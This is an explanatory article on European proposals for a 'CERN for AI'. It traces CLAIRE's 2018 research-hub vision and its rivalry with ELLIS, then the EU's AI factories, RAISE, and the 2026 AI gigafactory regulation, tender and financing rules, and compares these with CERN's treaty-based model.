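# European proposals for a "CERN for AI", from CLAIRE to the EU's AI gigafactories

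## What did CLAIRE ask for in 2018, and what did it take from CERN?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty in 1953, and it came into force the following year. Under that treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the member states build and run particle accelerators together, publish the results and do no work for the military. Each state has one vote in the governing council and pays a share that depends on its national income. In 2018, Germany paid 20.55% of the members' contributions and Bulgaria 0.29% (CERN, 2018). Most of the scientists who do research at CERN are employed elsewhere. At the end of 2017, it had 2,633 staff and some 12,200 users, who visited from nearly a thousand universities and institutes to use the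 shared machines.

A "CERN for AI" is any proposal for a large, jointly funded AI institution modelled on CERN. These proposals differ widely. The main European one came in June 2018 from the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE), a network of researchers who wanted a central research hub. From 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, also compared its own plans to CERN, especially those for very large computing centres.

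### The spring of 2018

CERN's history explains much of its appeal to AI researchers. *The European Commission is playing with words*, by two of CLAIRE's founders, Hoos and Irgens, describes the laboratory as a response to the loss of Europe's best scientists to the United States after the Second World War, when no European country could keep up with the Americans or the Soviets alone. In 2018 many European AI researchers thought their own field was suffering a similar brain drain, this time to American technology companies.

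Philipp Slusallek, a computer scientist at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, had already asked "Do we need a CERN for AI?" in an article for the OECD Forum that January. In a talk from about the same time, *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, he used the name for "Humane AI", a proposed EU research project that would have cost €100 million a year for ten years.

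On 10 April, 25 European countries pledged to spend more on AI research and to coordinate it better. On 24 April, a group of machine learning researchers published an open letter calling for a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), which would be a set of highly selective institutes in several countries. The Commission published its preliminary AI plan the next day.

Slusallek launched CLAIRE on 18 June 2018 with Holger Hoos, professor of machine learning at Leiden University, and Morten Irgens, vice rector of Oslo Metropolitan University. Their letter to European and national leaders was signed by 600 experts from 20 countries, including 102 fellows of EurAI, the European association of AI researchers, according to DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*. By September, when officials from the Commission and the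 French government spoke at a symposium in Brussels, CLAIRE had more than 2,100 supporters in 29 countries, according to its *We Need to Take Bold Steps to Keep Europe Competitive* (2018).

Governments were slower to endorse CLAIRE's vision. By the end of 2019, nine EU governments had done so in writing, according to CLAIRE's *Updates*. Germany and France, which together paid more than a third of the members' contributions to CERN, were not among them.

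### The vision document

*A European Vision for AI*, which the founders Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek wrote for the launch, sets out the plan. They worked under the slogan "all of AI, all of Europe" and focused on what they called human-centred AI, meaning systems that support human abilities rather than replace them.

The founders wanted Europe to fund "all of AI", which included logical reasoning, planning, optimisation, robotics and several other methods, as well as machine learning, in which a program improves by finding patterns in data. Europe already had strong groups across that range, and the founders expected future applications to combine techniques, especially where a system has to explain its conclusions. Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, who supported the launch, told DFKI that a narrow focus on deep learning was like expecting the invention of rubber tyres to produce better engines.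 Later developments have favoured the narrower focus, since the leading systems of the 2020s came out of machine learning on a very large scale.

CLAIRE's founders wanted to involve "all of Europe" partly for fairness and partly to widen the supply of skilled people. They argued that skilled people were already the limiting factor, so Europe could not rely on only a few rich centres. They also wanted researchers to agree on an "AI manifesto" about the limits of responsible use.

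The founders proposed an organisation built on a network of existing and new laboratories, whose leading researchers would choose the fundamental questions, discuss which approaches looked promising and organise joint work on them. Some laboratories would become Centres of Excellence and regional meeting points. The founders wanted to spread the centres across the European Economic Area and the EFTA countries, so that Norway and Switzerland could take part as well as EU members. Researchers at the centres would hold second appointments and spend part of their time elsewhere in the network.

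The centre of the planned network was the CLAIRE Hub, a new facility with a large data and computer centre, robotics and usability laboratories, and test facilities for autonomous transport, advanced agriculture and automated scientific experiments. It would keep a repository of datasets open to researchers across Europe, and programmers, interface specialists and hardware technicians would support visitors. The founders expected to work with EuroHPC, the EU's new supercomputing body, on computing for the whole network. *CLAIRE in a Nutshell*, a companion paper, described the Hub's computer centre as "Google-scale" and said the Hub would also coordinate large projects of special importance to Europe. The network's laboratories would carry out these projects, and the Hub would help to integrate them and scale them up.

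No researcher would have a permanent post at CLAIRE's central facility, because an institute with secure jobs and the best machines would recruit the leading people away from the laboratories it was meant to serve. Hoos told Riksen (2018), in *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene*, that he did not want an elite institute "that draws all the good people away". Scientists would instead come for a sabbatical or a shorter stay, work with people from other countries, and take what they had learned back to their own groups. The founders' example was Dagstuhl, a residential centre in Germany where computer scientists meet for seminars. Dagstuhl is arguably a closer model than CERN, which employs its own research physicists.

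### What came from CERN and what did not

Hoos and colleagues wrote that CERN had inspired CLAIRE "in part". The part they admired was the way physics laboratories across Europe work together to define research questions, develop experiments and publish, with a central facility to support them. AI research in Europe was fragmented by comparison.

CLAIRE's founders also wanted CERN's name recognition. They argued that physicists gain attention from their association with CERN while their home laboratories lose none of the scientific credit, and that CLAIRE could become a similar trademark for European AI. Hoos returned to the point in the interview with Riksen, where he said that CERN's brand recognition was what they "would also really like to achieve". A European institution that young people had heard of would be valuable to researchers who were losing students to Google.

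The founders deliberately departed from the CERN model in two ways. CLAIRE would work much more closely with industry, so that results reached companies quickly. It would also be more distributed, because AI has less need for a single experimental facility than particle physics does. This is presumably why they call CLAIRE the distributed "CERN for AI" towards the end of the document.

The point about the single facility is a large concession. Physicists gather in Geneva because the particle beam is there, whereas AI researchers can use a computer remotely. The case for one Hub therefore has to rest on cost and on the benefits of working face to face. Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam told Riksen that researchers need hardware and data at Google's scale, and that it makes no sense to build that several times over in different countries. This is a good reason to buy one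 very large computer together, but a weaker reason to put robotics laboratories and visiting scholars next to it. The founders justified those by the value of working face to face, and Hoos spoke of the "fantastic hallway conversations" at CERN.

The plan took nothing from CERN's constitution. Hoos and colleagues proposed no treaty, council of states or formula for sharing the cost, and wrote that they were deliberately leaving organisation and finance open at such an early stage. That was sensible in a call for signatures, but the treaty has kept CERN funded for decades, and CAIRNE later listed it first among the laboratory's strengths.

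### The price

CLAIRE did name a rough sum. In the *Nutshell* paper, CLAIRE asked for a total about one order of magnitude above that of an EU Flagship, for at least ten years, with contributions from the EU, national governments and industry. Flagships were very large EU research projects on emerging technologies. The first two, on graphene and on the human brain, were to receive €1 billion each over ten years, as CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reported in 2013. The arithmetic is short:

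- Total: 10 × €1 billion = €10 billion
- Per year, over ten years: €10 billion ÷ 10 = €1 billion

CLAIRE correctly described this as being in the same ballpark as CERN. In *Final 2018 Budget*, CERN's finance director, Steinacher (2017), expected 2018 revenues of 1,230 million Swiss francs and expenses of 1,269 million, or about €1.07 billion and €1.10 billion at that year's average rate of roughly 1.155 francs to the euro.

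CLAIRE's proposed budget matches CERN's only loosely. "One order of magnitude" need not mean exactly ten, and the same total spread over fifteen years would have come to only about €670 million a year. The two budgets also cover different things. CERN's pays for a shared site and its machines, while universities and national agencies pay most of the physicists who use them. CLAIRE's €1 billion a year had to cover the Hub as well as the Centres of Excellence, fellowships, large and small research projects, training, work with schools, and prizes. The *Nutshell* paper gives no separate figure for the Hub, but the Hub's share must have been well below €1 billion a year.

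CLAIRE itself pointed out this difference in December 2019, when it told its members that CERN's budget of about €1 billion a year came on top of what the participating laboratories spent at home. CLAIRE's own network, by then 341 groups and institutions, had a combined AI research budget of well over €300 million a year, which the organisers thought was less than a third of what Europe needed.

CLAIRE named its three kinds of contributor but did not say what share of the cost each would pay. By contrast, member states supplied 91% of CERN's revenue in 2018, and the European Commission expected member states and private sources to provide half the funding for the Flagships.

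Slusallek's first "CERN for AI", the Humane AI project, was the size of one Flagship, and within half a year the request was ten times larger. Even that probably wouldn't have bought computing on Google's scale. According to an estimate in CLAIRE's September press release, the United States had invested between €12 billion and €19 billion in commercial AI in 2017 alone.

### ELLIS and the joint call for computing

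ELLIS (2018) shared the worry about talent but proposed a very different design. It covered only machine learning and the fields that machine learning was changing most, such as computer vision and language processing. Its signatories believed that learning-based methods were driving the current AI revolution and offered the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence, and they did not want to dilute the effort.

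ELLIS was modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental organisation that works across six sites, according to Science Business. Its legal form was therefore closer to CERN's than CLAIRE's was, although it was CLAIRE that used the CERN name. Each ELLIS laboratory would be at a leading academic site, chosen only for academic excellence. Each could aim for about €100 million of infrastructure and an annual budget that rose to €30 million over the first ten years. The letter did not specify the number of laboratories, but ten of that size would have needed about €1 billion to build and up to €300 million a year to run, much less than CLAIRE requested.

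The sharpest disagreement was over jobs. ELLIS wanted to offer outstanding researchers permanent employment early on, with a career path up to the equivalent of a full professorship. Researchers from other countries would sit on the recruiting committees, to prevent hiring under pressure from national colleagues. ELLIS argued that a few exceptional people attract all the others, and that these people leave unless Europe can offer them freedom, visibility and a very good package. CLAIRE's founders feared that such posts would merely move the brain drain inside Europe, drawing researchers from many universities to a handful of institutes.

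Both fears were reasonable, and neither group offered much evidence beyond examples of institutions it admired. ELLIS seems to have had the better answer to American job offers, since a sabbatical at the Hub would not keep a researcher who was leaving for the salary, though it might have kept one leaving for the computers.

On 27 June 2018, nine days after its launch, CLAIRE announced that it and supporters of ELLIS would jointly press for common infrastructure, including computing "at Google scale". Machine learning needed computing on that scale, and CLAIRE thought automated reasoning, multi-agent systems and robotics did too. The two groups could share a machine without having to agree on what counts as AI or who should have a permanent post. They also endorsed each other's proposals. In February 2019, with encouragement from the Commission, CLAIRE began to work out criteria and possible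 locations for a European hub.

CLAIRE and ELLIS found it harder to cooperate on research. Later in 2019 they tried to write a joint bid for EU money to set up networks of AI research centres. According to CLAIRE, the ELLIS negotiators did not want to make human-centred, trustworthy AI the focus, and the two sides could not agree on which university should coordinate the project. They submitted separate bids.

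## How did the EU come to call its computing centres a CERN for AI?

### The lighthouse centre of 2020

The European Commission came close to adopting CLAIRE's central idea in February 2020. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document on funding and regulation, said that European AI research was fragmented and that no centre was large enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. It called for a "lighthouse centre of research, innovation and expertise" to coordinate the others and attract money and talent. It also reported that Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America.

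CLAIRE made the connection to CERN, which the passage on the lighthouse had not mentioned. In DFKI's *CLAIRE welcomes new EU plan*, Slusallek said that a hub inspired by CERN had been a key part of CLAIRE's vision since 2018. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'* (2020), Hoos called the White Paper a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN, and he now put the institute's size at up to 800 researchers. Leading scholars would receive large grants in return for spending part of their time there. In its formal response to the consultation, CLAIRE endorsed the plan again and saw "considerable potential" in a CERN-inspired lighthouse, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020).

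ELLIS still preferred a network. Its scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, told Times Higher Education that the term AI now covered so many different needs that no single organisation could meet them all. Choosing where to put a central institute was also awkward, since governments might fear that it would undercut their national strategies.

The Commission's commitments were closer to ELLIS's position than to CLAIRE's. It had called for one lighthouse but promised only to help create "excellence and testing centres", in the plural, with European, national and private money. The lighthouse was never created, and the EU instead paid for networks of research centres. *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), by the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, lists other measures the EU paid for: investment in AI start-ups, time on supercomputers,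 sites for testing and experiments, and shared data collections.

CLAIRE thought this had been a mistake. In its June 2023 statement *AI made in Europe*, Hoos and Irgens wrote that EU investment in AI had mostly failed, and they blamed "a plethora of relatively modest investments" that coordination was supposed to turn into something large. They still wanted the EU to keep funding the research networks, and for longer. Europe had certainly fallen further behind by then, but a single public centre might not have prevented this, because the American lead came from companies rather than a public laboratory.

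### EuroHPC and the AI factories

Of these measures, the supercomputers matter most here, because the Commission later built its own "CERN for AI" on them. The EU and a group of countries set up EuroHPC in 2018, the year CLAIRE launched, to buy and run supercomputers jointly, and they share the cost with private partners. According to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), eight countries outside the EU belonged to EuroHPC in April 2025, including Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, and Switzerland was about to join. Three of its machines, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, then ranked eighth, ninth and eleventh in the world.

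In January 2024 the Commission proposed to use this network for AI by creating "AI factories", centres around EuroHPC supercomputers that offer developers computing time, data, training and technical help. The first call for applications closed in November 2024. EuroHPC chose seven groups of applicants, then six more in March 2025. It planned to buy nine new supercomputers designed for AI and upgrade an existing one. A country without such a machine can open an "antenna", an office through which its researchers and companies use a factory's computer in another country. By April 2026 there were 19 factories and 13 antennas, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

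Companies, researchers and public authorities can apply for computing time at an AI factory if they are based in the EU or in a country associated with the relevant programmes. Start-ups, smaller companies and selected EU-funded research projects have priority. The rules also set aside time for emergencies and for strategic EU projects, such as a digital model of the Earth. CLAIRE had designed its Hub for visiting scientists, but at an AI factory an academic without an EU grant seems to have lower priority than a start-up.

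The Commission expected total investment in supercomputers and AI factories to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. In 2018, CLAIRE had asked for about the same total over ten years. But the EU and its members spent the money on computers in many countries, with no central institute or common research programme.

### The €100 billion moonshot

By 2023 others besides CLAIRE were talking about a CERN for AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed the idea with the American president, and CLAIRE warned in its June statement that it would be "tragic" if the EU missed its chance to lead. ChatGPT and similar systems had also changed what the researchers were asking for.

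On 7 November 2023 CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of robotics companies and laboratories, published a joint proposal, *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*. Its goal was to give Europeans trustworthy European alternatives to foreign companies' generative AI systems by the end of the decade. The two groups called a system trustworthy if it met the EU's seven criteria, which in their view no existing system did. A CERN for AI, organised much like the Hub and network of 2018, would carry out the project.

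The price had changed far more. CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, from EU members and associated countries including the United Kingdom:

- Per year, over six years: €100 billion ÷ 6 = about €16.7 billion
- Compared with CLAIRE's request in 2018: €16.7 billion ÷ €1 billion = about 17 times as much per year

They said the annual figure was 12 times CERN's budget, 73% of NASA's and about a tenth of the EU's. They added that the Apollo programme cost €240 billion, adjusted for inflation.

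These comparisons show how large the request was, but not why it had to be that large. The three-page proposal doesn't divide the sum between computers, data and salaries, and at this price CERN was no longer a guide to cost. The purpose had also narrowed. In 2018 the founders wanted Europe to fund every branch of AI, but five years later their main goal was a European answer to ChatGPT, which required a great deal of computing power. This brought CLAIRE somewhat closer to the case that the Commission would soon make for its gigafactories.

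No government committed money on this scale.

### How the idea reached the Commission's president

The comparison also reached the Commission through its scientific advisers. Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Iliana Ivanova had asked the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a panel of seven academics, how Europe could speed up the use of AI in science. In April 2024 the group recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would give researchers at public institutions computing power, cloud services, good datasets, specialist help and training. A separate European AI in Science Council would award grants. The group called EDIRAS a distributed "CERN for AI in research", a comparison that went back to a foresight exercise by European academies.

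CLAIRE wanted the moonshot to build better AI, whereas the advisers wanted EDIRAS mainly to help scientists in other fields, especially those where AI was still rare. They explicitly did not want a single flagship goal.

Hoos objected on the day the advice came out that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024) replied in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* with three reasons for a distributed institute. It would be open to researchers in every discipline and country. A central one could draw the best people away from their universities and companies. The third reason was that a review had recently criticised the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, for a governance structure that did not represent the whole research community.

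The first reason is the strongest given EDIRAS's purpose, because a historian in Porto who needs help with a language model has little use for a hub in another country. The second overlooks CLAIRE's plan to have no permanent academics at the Hub. The Turing example is weaker still, since the reviewers' remedy was a more diverse board, which a central institute can also have. Grobert and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no consensus among scientists. Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposed combining the competing plans in one large initiative.

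Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as Commission president, took up the comparison in her programme, *Europe's Choice*, on 18 July 2024. Von der Leyen (2024) promised a European AI Research Council where Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She gave the council one sentence and specified no budget, legal form or location. European Interest (2024) reported that Grobert welcomed the promise as a sign that the advisers' proposal was "gaining traction" and repeated the case for a distributed model. The council's name suggests the advisers' influence more than CLAIRE's. Two paragraphs earlier in the programme, von der Leyen had promised start-ups and industry access to supercomputers through the AI factories, but she did not yet compare the computers to CERN.

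### The comparison moves to the gigafactories

Seven months later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen announced AI gigafactories, computing centres big enough for the largest models (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She wanted them to "replicate the success story of the CERN laboratory". CERN, she said, had the world's largest particle accelerator and allowed the best minds to work together. The gigafactories would similarly supply computing power and bring together researchers, entrepreneurs and investors.

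The money was to come through InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion through the European AI Champions Initiative, and von der Leyen said the EU would "top up" this by €50 billion. A €20 billion fund would finance the gigafactories, starting with four. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) quotes her describing the scheme as a "unique public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI". The Commission intended to take its first contribution from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

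Some of the other figures in the speech were overstated. Von der Leyen said that the EU had set up 12 AI factories within a few months and was investing €10 billion in them. But the European Commission announced that day that it had named seven and would soon name five more. Its later Action Plan shows that the €10 billion covered seven years of spending on supercomputers as well as the factories.

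In that plan, adopted on 9 April 2025, the European Commission made the comparison more cautiously. It described the gigafactories as inspired by "the ambition that underlies CERN" and no longer spoke of replicating the laboratory. It expected up to five sites, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, compared with at most 25,000 in the best AI factory. The sites would support "moonshots" in areas such as healthcare, robotics and scientific discovery.

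The Commission wanted the gigafactories to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, with hundreds of trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training). It expected the next generation of these models to make a leap towards artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that can handle highly complex and diverse tasks and match human capabilities. Europe would need far more computing power to lead in that generation. This aim fits poorly with the Paris speech, in which von der Leyen said that Europe should focus on bringing AI into industry. A company that adapts an existing model for a factory floor rarely needs 100,000 processors. Machines of that size are justified mostly by the ambition to train frontier models, or by sharing each site among a great many users.

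The comparison probably moved from a research council to computing centres largely because the centres were easier to set up. EuroHPC already existed and had experience buying computers, whereas a laboratory modelled on CERN would have needed a treaty, and most governments had not endorsed even CLAIRE's outline. A gigafactory also resembles a particle accelerator in being too expensive for most users to buy alone.

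Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of taking a concept with wide support and changing its meaning to suit something else. They have a point, since CLAIRE had asked for a research organisation and the Commission was offering computing capacity. But the term had never had a fixed meaning. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a list of publications on the idea, begins in 2017, before CLAIRE existed. CLAIRE's founders had also called their plan a *distributed* CERN for AI, so spreading the Commission's sites across Europe was a much smaller departure from the original proposal than the lack of a shared research programme.

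### RAISE, the second "CERN for AI"

The Commission still planned to create the research council that von der Leyen had promised in 2024, alongside the gigafactories. In the Action Plan, the Commission gave the council a second name, Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), and asked for comments on its plans for AI in science.

CERN replied in June 2025, together with three other intergovernmental laboratories that work on molecular biology, astronomy and materials. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, 2025) proposed a high-level council to set the strategy and a small number of centres of excellence with a focused research programme. Some of these centres could be at large existing research organisations, presumably including the four laboratories. The paper also called for the EU to reserve time for scientists at the AI factories and gigafactories from the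 start. The laboratories had an obvious interest in this design, but it is still striking that when CERN had the chance to say what a CERN for AI should be, it recommended a federation rather than a new laboratory.

The Commission launched a pilot of RAISE in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It was to be a "virtual institute" that would pool computing power, data, talent and research funding, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). A director at the Commission, Maria Cristina Russo, explained that there would be no new physical institute and that RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. The main grants, as Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) listed them, were:

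| Purpose | € million |
|---|---|
| Large AI models for fields such as materials and climate science | 30 |
| Laboratory automation | 32 |
| Doctoral network | 30 |
| Networks of excellence in materials, agriculture and the environment | 28 |
| Setting up a secretariat | 3 |

These add up to €123 million, so some of them may fall outside the pilot. The whole pilot would have paid for little more than a month of CERN's operations in 2018.

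The Commission earmarked a much larger amount, €600 million from Horizon Europe, to buy researchers time at the gigafactories, so the research budget will help to finance the computing centres. RAISE's largest resource therefore depended on machines that did not yet exist.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank with its own design for a CERN for AI, had already criticised the strategy behind RAISE in October. Its staff argued in Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* that the Commission was trying to do three jobs that need different institutions:

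- To help academics, RAISE would mainly have to provide computing time and grants. Europe has few AI companies that could use the results, however, so much of the benefit might go abroad.
- To turn research into products, it would need a small agency with the freedom to take risks quickly, like ARPA in the United States or SPRIN-D in Germany. A network that works by consensus would be too slow.
- To build frontier models, it would need its own staff in one place and far more money, much sooner than the next EU budget in 2028.

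Without a choice between them, RAISE could end up as "everything and nothing at once", in the words of the Centre for Future Generations.

After three sessions on RAISE at its Copenhagen launch, Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, told Science Business that he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". University groups were more supportive but wanted more money. There were also complaints that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029 because of the way Horizon Europe works. The gigafactories were supposed to help Europe catch up, but Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, said that in the longer term the Commission wanted to look beyond large language models and was "not really trying to chase the train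 now".

RAISE has since become more definite, mostly as a service for academics. The European Science Foundation leads SCIANCE, a €3 million project that began in January 2026 and is testing how a permanent secretariat might operate. According to OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026), the project will also draw up a research agenda, starting with five areas that range from physics to the humanities. The Commission has invited academics to apply for a scientific advisory board, as Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* reported. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission opened three online platforms: a forum, an observatory and the RAISE Hub, which is a website, unlike the Hub that CLAIRE had proposed.

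At the same summit the Commission asked companies and foundations to contribute models, computing time, software and training. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to make pledges, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Google will give 200 RAISE-funded researchers chosen by the Commission access to scientific tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, according to trend.at's *Google stellt seine KI europäischen Forschern zur Verfügung* (2026). This is useful to the researchers but fits poorly with the Commission's claim at the launch that RAISE would strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Mistral's contribution fits the claim better. The company is working with CERN on what the Commission describes as the largest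 foundation model in physics, a general model that scientists can adapt to different tasks.

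## How are the gigafactories meant to work, and do they resemble CERN?

### The law and the tender

The Council of the EU explained that EuroHPC's existing rules did not equip it to set up gigafactories. Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150 provided the new legal basis and came into force on 20 January 2026, according to briefing slides on gov.pl. To qualify as a gigafactory, a facility must have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factory.

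The regulation allows two kinds of public support. The EU and the states can pay part of the cost of the computers upfront, or they can promise to buy computing time once the computers are running. Before the tender, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking told governments and companies that it meant to let bidders choose between the two. The tender it opened on 30 July 2026 offers only the promise to buy computing time. This protects the public from paying for a site that never opens, but the companies have to raise all the money first.

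The planned number of sites has grown from four in February 2025 to "up to five" that April and "up to seven" now. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* put the latest increase down to strong interest from governments and industry, and reported that 18 EU countries had signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly. Some of the sites have also become smaller. The Commission's Action Plan had promised more than 100,000 advanced processors at each, but EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two sizes and build each in two phases:

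| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |

EuroHPC counts chips in units of the Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022, so a site with newer chips needs fewer of them. Europe's most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. In its first phase, a medium gigafactory could therefore be hardly bigger than JUPITER. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but the EU will not pay extra.

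### Who pays for what

EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. It wants a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" in which the public is an important customer rather than the owner. The financing has four steps:

1. Companies form a consortium and bid. EuroHPC's Governing Board ranks the bids with help from independent experts.
2. EuroHPC and the host country sign a contract with each winner to buy computing time at an agreed price.
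3. The consortium raises the money, builds the site and opens it within 18 months of signing. Only then do the public buyers start to pay, in instalments over five years.
4. If the next EU budget provides the money, the public buyers sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site to its full size.

The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match them. The 17% applies to chips, storage, networks, racks, the cooling and power supply for the computers, and the software needed to run them. It leaves out the building, site preparation, general utilities and running costs, all of which fall to the consortium. For a large site with €4 billion of computing infrastructure, the sums are:

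- EU: 17% × €4 billion = at most €680 million
- Participating states: at least the same again, so €680 million
- Together: €1.36 billion, or 34% of the computing infrastructure
- Not covered by public purchases: €2.64 billion, plus the building and running costs

At a medium site with the same equipment, the EU would pay only €500 million, its ceiling for that size. The states must at least match the EU's contribution, but if they offer more, EuroHPC reduces their contributions to the EU's level, unless they want to buy extra computing time under the EU's state aid rules.

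Most of the €680 million is also uncertain. The EU has committed only the first-phase money, which is at most €200 million for a large site and €1 billion for all seven. A further €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which the governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. These two sums and matching national money make up the €10 billion of public funding in the announcement, alongside at least €20 billion from private investors.

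The private figure is a minimum. For the EU to spend its full €5 billion under the 17% rule, the consortia would have to buy €29.4 billion of computing infrastructure (€5 billion ÷ 0.17), which is almost the whole €30 billion, before paying for any buildings. So either companies will invest well over €20 billion or the public will pay less than €10 billion.

In return, the public buyers get services as well as access to chips. At medium sites, half of the computing time they buy in the first phase is for developing models on a managed platform, and half is for ready-to-use AI services, such as existing models that a small company or public office can use. At large sites, the split is 60 to 40. If a public user needs much of the machine at once to train a very large model, the consortium only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis". This is a weak guarantee for a scheme that the Commission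 justified by the need to train frontier models.

The consortium must find customers for the rest of its capacity. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand, which makes part of the revenue predictable but leaves the commercial risk with the companies.

Some companies think that risk is too high. Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* that Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, had set conditions for taking part because the terms of the tender suggested the site would be underused. Deutsche Telekom had meanwhile sold out the first stage of its own AI centre in Munich and was doubling the number of chips there, at a cost of almost €250 million, so there is demand for AI computing in Germany. But the Munich centre will need 20 megawatts, a sixth of what a medium gigafactory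 must have for its computers alone, and filling a site as large as a gigafactory is much riskier.

### Late governments and unsettled bidders

The tender was originally due to close on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived. The lack of bids is only a weak sign of trouble, since companies often file large bids in the last few days and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

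The next delay is more worrying. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for large ones. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share. Under the regulation, they should have committed it before the tender opened. By 5 December, EuroHPC had not announced how many consortia had bid for the large sites.

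Several groups had made their plans public by then. Portugal wants a site at Sines, on its Atlantic coast, and was ready to spend up to €200 million on computing time if EuroHPC matched it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The €200 million is the first-phase contribution for a large site. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

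On 16 November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint bid to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). EuroHPC allows such a network if at least one site eventually has 75,000 chips. The Swedish site did not yet have a location.

The day after the deadline for large sites, Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, cited a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that the telecoms company Vodafone and the web host Ionos were leaving a German consortium led by the construction company Hochtief.

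### CAIRNE's six attributes of CERN

Hoos and Irgens, now chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, deny that any of this amounts to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens set out six attributes that CAIRNE considers essential to CERN's success. The gigafactories compare with them as follows:

| What CAIRNE credits at CERN | What the gigafactories have | Match |
|---|---|---|
| An international treaty | An EU regulation, a joint purchasing agreement and contracts with companies | No |
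| Independence from industry, single countries and the Commission, with public money only | Private consortia that build and run the sites and raise most of the money | No |
| A council with a scientific and a political delegate from each country | A public body that oversees ownership, purpose and access | Slight |
| Large, stable funding over decades | Five years of purchases per site, with four-fifths of the EU's money still uncommitted | Partial |
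| One site that concentrates people, money and equipment | Up to seven projects, some of them in several countries | No |
| Researchers who visit and then return home | Customers who use the machines remotely | No |

The most important difference is ownership. CERN's member states own the accelerators and decide together what to build next, while a gigafactory is a business with a large public customer. Major changes in its ownership or purpose need approval from a public oversight body, which can also block access for foreign users who might threaten European security but doesn't set a research programme.

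Gigafactories also divide costs and benefits between states differently from CERN. CERN's members contribute according to national income, so a poor country can take part in experiments it could never have financed. A gigafactory needs a host government that can match the EU's money, and each government receives computing time in return for what it spends. Countries without a site can also buy time, and the EU's share of the time could help researchers in poorer countries. But national budgets will largely determine where the machines go.

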